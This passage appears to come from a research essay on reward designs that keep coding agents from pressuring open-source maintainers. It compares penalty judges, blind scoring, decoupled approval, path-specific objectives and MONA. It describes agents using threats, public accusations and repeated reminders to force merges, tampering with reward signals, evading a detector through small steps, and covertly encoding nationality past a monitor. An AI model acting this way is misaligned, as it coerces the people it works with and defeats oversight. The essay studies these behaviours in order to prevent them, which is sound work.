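The first question is based on a rule that Liu and colleagues gave their simulated listener: end the conversation after two or more turns of repetition or emotional pressure with no new information, evidence or concession. The judge should see the whole thread and anything the agent has published elsewhere about the reviewer, because each daily reminder looks harmless by itself. Penalty points should add up across messages, with the tenth reminder adding as many as the second. A good argument shouldn't cancel the penalty for a threat in the same message.

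Under this rubric, a reply that reports a new running time and attaches the script scores 0, even if it tells the maintainer he was wrong. The invented message, which mentions a fourth attempt, users who are "paying for your delay" and an upcoming post about who is responsible, scores 5. MJ Rathbun's post made a real argument for judging code on its merits, and that argument would have scored 0 if posted alone as a single comment in the thread. The post scores 6 because it also guesses at Shambaugh's insecurity and makes a public accusation.

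A justified complaint is harder to score. Suppose a maintainer insults an agent's operator, and the agent reports him to the project's conduct committee. The report could have unpleasant consequences for him, but a rubric that penalised it would protect abusive reviewers. The judge can check whether those consequences depend on whether he merges the patch. It should not penalise a single factual report that goes to the people the project has appointed and contains no request about the patch. Offering to withdraw the report if he merges is a threat, even if the complaint is true.

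The same test helps with deadlines. Someone who finds a security hole may tell the maintainer privately and set a date for making it public, so that users can protect themselves. That is acceptable if the hole is real and the date stays the same no matter who fixes it. If the agent will stay silent only if the maintainer merges its patch, the message should receive the full 4 points.

Honest judges will disagree about other cases. "Forty people have reported this bug" is information about demand, but a maintainer may also read it as blame. An agent could also hold back five test results and send one a day, so that every message contains something new. The judge could count results the agent already had as a single reply, but it would need the agent's records to know when each test ran.

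Before any training, a developer should therefore have maintainers score a sample of messages, and measure how often the judge misses each of threats, personal remarks and reminders, and how often it penalises honest replies. Those rates determine how large each penalty has to be. The developer should repeat the measurement during training with messages from the latest version of the agent, which may have learned forms of pressure that weren't in the first sample. Private emails to a maintainer and other unrecorded messages would not be counted unless the agent can write only through channels that the developer logs.

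## Rewards that do not depend on the reviewer's reaction

A developer can choose a reward that stays the same however the reviewer reacts, rather than trying to outweigh the gains from pressure with a penalty. Pressure then does not increase the reward, so even a weak judge can discourage it. But a maintainer's reaction also contains useful information about the patch, and each way of ignoring it loses some of that information.

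### A second reviewer who sees only the patch

In the simplest design, the maintainer still decides whether to merge the patch, but the agent's reward is a score from a second reviewer who has not seen the discussion. When the discussion ends, a program sends that reviewer only the final patch.

Suppose the second reviewer gives a revised patch 0.30 and an unrevised one 0.05 (both numbers are invented). The four responses from the earlier worked example then earn the following.

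| Response to the first rejection | Reward for a merge | Blind score |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the patch | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Press the maintainer, with the patch unchanged | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Revise and press | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Accept the refusal | 0 | 0.05 |

Under blind scoring, pressuring the reviewer adds nothing to the agent's reward, whether or not the agent also revises. If the agent starts by choosing each response equally often, twenty updates raise the share of attempts with a revision from 50% to 99%, while the share with pressure stays at 50%. Blind scoring therefore keeps training from teaching the agent to pressure reviewers, but it doesn't remove a habit the model already had, such as one it picked up from human quarrels.

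A small penalty would remove the habit of pressuring reviewers. With a penalty of 0.05 and a judge that catches 40% of the pressure, the share falls to 40% after twenty updates and 12% after a hundred. Under the merge reward, the penalty had to exceed 0.30 with the same judge.

A blind score also doesn't reward an agent for persuading the maintainer fairly, for example by answering an objection with a new test result. If the judge sometimes mistakes such replies for pressure, training will slowly discourage them, because no reward offsets the mistaken penalties. The developer can reduce this problem by giving the second reviewer any tests and benchmarks the agent attached, to run independently, but not the agent's messages.

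Blind human scores are also noisy. METR, an evaluation group, had four maintainers from three projects judge 296 patches by AI models and 47 by people, without telling them which were which (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The projects had already merged all 47 human patches, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They also rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and the human patches averaged about 90%. A graded score may therefore suit training better than a yes-or-no verdict. Noise slows learning, but it affects patches from polite and pushy agents alike, so it doesn't reward agents for pressuring reviewers.

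Automated tests are a cheaper kind of blind scorer, but they miss much of what maintainers care about. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. Some of those patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others ignored the project's standards. The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be lower for current agents.

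A blind scorer also lacks knowledge that a maintainer has. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, pull requests often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the merged code and the tests don't always match. A blind scorer might have rated pull request 31132 highly, since nothing in the code showed that matplotlib had reserved the issue for newcomers. The scorer would need the project's rules and its list of open requests as well as the patch, and still wouldn't know what the maintainers had recently decided among themselves.

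An agent could also move its persuasion into the patch, for example with a code comment that reads "Urgent: thousands of users are blocked until this is merged." A program could strip every comment before scoring, but then the reviewer couldn't judge whether the comments explain the code. Having someone else check the comments for appeals to the reviewer would be better. Stripping comments also wouldn't help with code that only looks right, which the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment often approved.

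The second reviewer must also be someone the agent can't pressure. MJ Rathbun published its accusations on the open web, where any other matplotlib maintainer could read them. A second reviewer from the same project might judge the next patch leniently to avoid being accused too.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Sometimes the agent can influence every supervisor available to the developer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to learn even from a supervisor whose scores the agent can distort. At each step, the agent chooses two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training then uses that score to change the agent's probability of choosing the scored action.

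Suppose a polite reply deserves a score of 0.6 and a threat deserves 0.2, but a threat frightens the supervisor into adding 0.5 to whatever he scores next. Ordinary training then favours the threat, because it scores 0.7 and the polite reply scores 0.6. With decoupled approval, the frightened supervisor is usually scoring a different message from the one that scared him. If half of the messages the agent posts are threats, fear raises the average score of both kinds of message by 0.25. Polite replies then average 0.85 and threats 0.45, which is the same 0.4 gap as without any fear.

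The general argument is short. Call the action in the question *k*, its true score *δ(k)* and the distortion *c*. The supervisor's answer is

d = δ(k) + c

Training adjusts the agent in the direction that makes *k* more likely, in proportion to this answer. Because the agent chose *k* independently of the action that caused *c*, on average the distortion makes no choice more or less likely.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's score, and the agent could move the blocks.

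| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| A reward the agent couldn't tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The penalty failed even though the detector had caught all of an earlier agent's tampering. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. A coding agent that replaces threats with daily reminders would be doing something similar.

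Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when scoring each action by the supervisor's approval, with no credit for later rewards, cut tampering to 18%. The agent no longer searched for the blocks, though it still moved them if it came across them.

The approval in these experiments came from a neural network that had learned from the true reward, so it was much more accurate than a person and did not tire. The guarantee also assumes that a distortion raises every score by the same amount, but a threat about one patch may make the maintainer view only that patch more favorably. If fear raises only the scores he gives to threats in the example above, threats still score lower when they make up less than 80% of what the agent posts, but score higher above that share. Uesato and colleagues likewise suspected that the method could still work in such cases if the agent rarely chose the actions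 that distort approval.

For code review, it would be safer to combine decoupling with a supervisor the agent can't write to. The supervisor's job would be hard, because it would often mean judging a comment that nobody posted, without seeing how the maintainer would have answered it.

### Counting only the influence that runs through the work

Both of these designs leave the maintainer's decision out of the reward. A third approach keeps the decision but removes the effect of pressure on it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. They give a person's political beliefs as an example, and a maintainer's fatigue or fear would also fit.

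The method rewards an agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part. The developer picks a harmless default action, estimates how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had taken it, and calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed that way. For a coding agent, the default could be submitting the patch and then waiting. The reward would then be the chance that a maintainer in his usual state would merge the final patch.

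In the worked example, an agent that revises its patch earns 0.30 whether or not it also pressures the maintainer. If it applies pressure without revising the patch, it earns 0, assuming that its whole 0.20 chance of a merge came from wearing the maintainer down.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short one gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as if the person were still standing there. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. A coding agent trained this way would have no reason to exhaust a maintainer, but it could still take advantage of one whom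 other contributors had exhausted.

This approach has an advantage over blind scoring because it can still reward honest argument. The developer would treat the maintainer's fatigue and fear as delicate but allow influence through his beliefs about the code. A true benchmark result would then count toward the reward, but so would an invented one, since it also changes what he believes about the code. The developer would need a separate check for lies.

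The method's main weakness is that nobody can observe how the same maintainer would have decided that day without the fourth reminder. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments alone can't identify these effects once they extend over several steps. A simulator can identify them by replaying the same reviewer with his mood held fixed, but the result is only as accurate as the simulated reviewer.

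An agent can still do harm without an incentive to pressure reviewers. In a simulated article recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate made those preferences change more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still changed because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had some effect. Similarly, an agent with no incentive to tire maintainers could still tire them by opening fifty polite pull requests a week.

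### MONA and credit for each step

An agent may send a maintainer several reminders over many steps. If the maintainer gives in after the fourth, ordinary reinforcement learning credits all four for the merge. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (*MONA*), a training method developed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), prevents this. An overseer scores each step when the agent takes it, based on how useful it seems for the rest of the task. Training credits the step only with that score and any immediate reward, not with later rewards such as the merge.

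In code review, the overseer might give +0.3 to a first reminder sent after a week's silence and −0.2 to each of the next three. These scores would not change even if the maintainer merged the patch an hour after the fourth reminder. The developer must also keep the merge from counting as the immediate reward for the fourth reminder, or that reminder would still get credit for the merge.

The researchers tested MONA in three settings, each with a trick that took more than one step. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

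In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward depended on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write simple tests that almost any code could pass, so its measured score rose while its code did badly on separate, hidden tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its code did better on the hidden tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the starting point somewhat artificial.

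The second task was to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Under MONA, its accuracy was about the highest possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its decisions.

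*MONA three month later*, a follow-up to *MONA*, reports that the hidden code appeared even with no penalty for mentioning nationality, so the monitor wasn't needed to produce it. The follow-up suggests that the model's ordinary safety training was responsible. Similarly, a coding agent that already avoids open hostility might press maintainers politely from the start, without having learned to evade a judge.

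The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives rates from the original researchers' published data. The agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games with ordinary training and in none with MONA, where it behaved as intended in 99.9% of games.

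These results depend on how the overseer forms an opinion. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by the result a fixed copy of the model achieved with it, instead of by the overseer's judgement. The model again learned to covertly include nationality in the text, because summaries that did so led to better results.

The same mistake would be easy to make in code review. An overseer who judges a message by whether it will get the patch merged will approve a fourth reminder if fourth reminders usually work. The overseer has to judge instead whether the message is reasonable to send. A language model trained to predict merges would therefore be a bad overseer, even if its predictions were accurate.

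MONA also doesn't stop one-step tricks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, where one flattering answer can win approval at once. A single threat could do the same if the maintainer were also the overseer. With a separate overseer, the threat would have to fool or frighten someone other than its target, which is harder. The agent would still have a reason to make its messages look good to the overseer.

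MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues considered it probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. They were mainly concerned with future agents whose plans people can't follow. The argument for using MONA on coding agents is instead that little would be lost by relying on a maintainer's foresight for messages, since an experienced maintainer can usually tell whether a reminder is reasonable. Tests or blind scores would be used for the code.

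Human overseers can't score every message in a large training run, so a model would probably have to learn their judgements. Heath tried this in the camera game, replacing perfect approval with simple learned classifiers. The best agent never scored twice, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This shows that a weak overseer can leave an agent harmless but nearly useless. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that can hardly push a box also has little chance to cheat by pushing one, so the result doesn't settle whether learned approval is safe.

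### Smaller changes to a merge reward

A company that wants to keep rewarding merges could make one of several changes that are easier to build than the designs above, but each leaves some reward for pressure or creates a new problem.

The first change is to stop treating a respected refusal as a failure. If the agent receives a reward of 0.25 for accepting a final refusal, it will leave a project alone when pressing has only a 0.04 chance of success. This helps most when projects refuse on grounds of policy. It does little when the agent can still fix the patch, because revising and pressing earns 0.42 on average. It also encourages the agent to give up on any patch with less than a 0.25 chance of success. An agent that chooses its own issues could even open requests that projects are sure to refuse, then withdraw them and receive 0.25 each time. The company would have to choose the issues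 itself and reward withdrawal only when a maintainer clearly means the refusal to be final.

The company could also drop an episode from training once a maintainer has given a final no. Pressing him afterwards would then earn no reward, provided the company also dropped the cases in which he later changed his mind. But dropping refusals removes the evidence that careless patches fail more often. Suppose maintainers merge 60% of careful patches and 20% of careless ones, and firmly refuse the rest. Without the refusals, both kinds appear to succeed every time, so the reward no longer favors careful work. It would be better to end the episode at the refusal with a reward of 0 and ignore whatever follows. The agent would still have a reason to press before the refusal, and it would get no credit for correcting a maintainer who had refused because he misread a benchmark.

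Penalising the agent for using reviewers' time would account for something that counting merges ignores. If each minute reduces the agent's reward by 0.005, pressure that takes up thirty minutes of a maintainer's day loses it 0.15 to gain 0.12. However, a frightened maintainer may merge quickly to end the matter, and the penalty would then favour frightening him. It would also favour merges that nobody read. Penalising the agent for each message instead would avoid the first problem, but the agent could write one very long message. Companies would also need to measure reviewers' time. Peralta and colleagues had no data on how long reviews took, so they couldn't estimate how much effort went into the human help that some merged patches needed.

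Finally, a company could wait to see whether the project keeps the merged code, much as Cursor measures whether users keep its edits. Waiting reduces the reward for forcing through bad patches. In an invented example where projects keep 90% of revised patches and 40% of unrevised ones for three months, the reward for pressing with an unchanged patch falls from 0.20 to 0.08. But revising and pressing still earns 0.378, compared with 0.27 for revising quietly, because most of the code merged through pressure was good. A maintainer who gave in may also hesitate to remove the code. And after three months, the company may have replaced the version of the agent that wrote it.

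| Design | Where researchers have tried it | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind scoring | METR used it to evaluate language models' patches, not to train agents that write to reviewers | The maintainer's knowledge and credit for fair argument |
| Decoupled approval | A simulated 3D world, without language models | Supervisors must judge actions nobody took |
| Path-specific objectives | A toy problem and a simulated recommender, without language models | Requires a reliable model of the reviewer |
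| MONA | A language model in two-step tasks, and a grid game | Good strategies the overseer can't foresee |
| Neutral refusals, ending at a final no, time charges | Proposals | Persistence when it is justified, or careful review |
| Waiting to see if code survives | A proposal for rewarding merges | Speed |

Combining blind scoring of the code with MONA-style approval of the messages looks like the best choice for a coding agent. The blind score gives the agent a reason to improve the patch, and the overseer can reward a useful reply without knowing whether it persuaded the reviewer. No published experiment has tested the combination on agents that argue with maintainers.

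### An experiment to compare them

Such an experiment would first have to establish whether pressure works on maintainers. Researchers could recruit fifty maintainers and ask each to review fifteen pull requests in private copies of real projects. After rejecting a patch, a maintainer would receive one of three replies chosen at random: a plain notice that a revision is ready, the same notice with a new test result, or the same notice with pressure. The revision would be equally good in each case.

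With 250 requests for each kind of reply, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the merge rate from 30% to 42%. METR's four maintainers reviewed 343 patches between them, so a total of 750 requests is feasible. Using fifty reviewers would also show whether a few give in while most resist.

The maintainers would have to consent, and the researchers shouldn't search for anything about the maintainers' real lives. These limits make threats hard to study, because a volunteer who knows that no hostile post will appear has little to fear. The estimate for reminders would therefore be more realistic than the one for threats.

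The researchers would then use the maintainers' decisions to build a simulated reviewer and train copies of one language-model agent against it. The copies would differ only in their reward:

- merges alone
- merges with a penalty for pressure
- merges, with the episode ending at a final no
- blind scores
- decoupled approval
- a path-specific objective
- MONA with a separate overseer

An eighth copy would receive no further training. Each trained version would need at least three training runs, since an agent could learn a bad habit by chance in a single run. Every agent should be able to edit code, comment and publish posts on a closed test network.

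The main test would give each agent 1,000 recorded refusals from the first stage, so it wouldn't need live maintainers. For half of the refusals, the agent's instructions would include "Don't stand down". People who didn't know how an agent had been trained would score its messages with the rubric for pressure. About 435 refusals per agent would be enough to distinguish a 5% rate of pressure from a 10% rate, so using 1,000 would also make it possible to compare the two sets of instructions.

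The researchers should also measure patch quality with blind reviewers, record how often an agent accepts a final no, and count honest replies, since an agent that avoids pressuring people by never answering them would be of little use. The merge-trained, blind-scored and MONA agents should then each handle about 250 requests with a new group of maintainers. Those maintainers would report how long each review took and whether they felt pressured, which would show whether good behaviour towards the simulated reviewer carries over to people.

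If the agents trained on merges pressured reviewers more than both the untrained agent and the blind-scored agents did, the merge reward would be the likely cause. If the blind-scored agents applied just as much pressure as the merge-trained ones, the cause would more likely be something the two kinds of training share, and changing the reward would not be enough to fix the problem.
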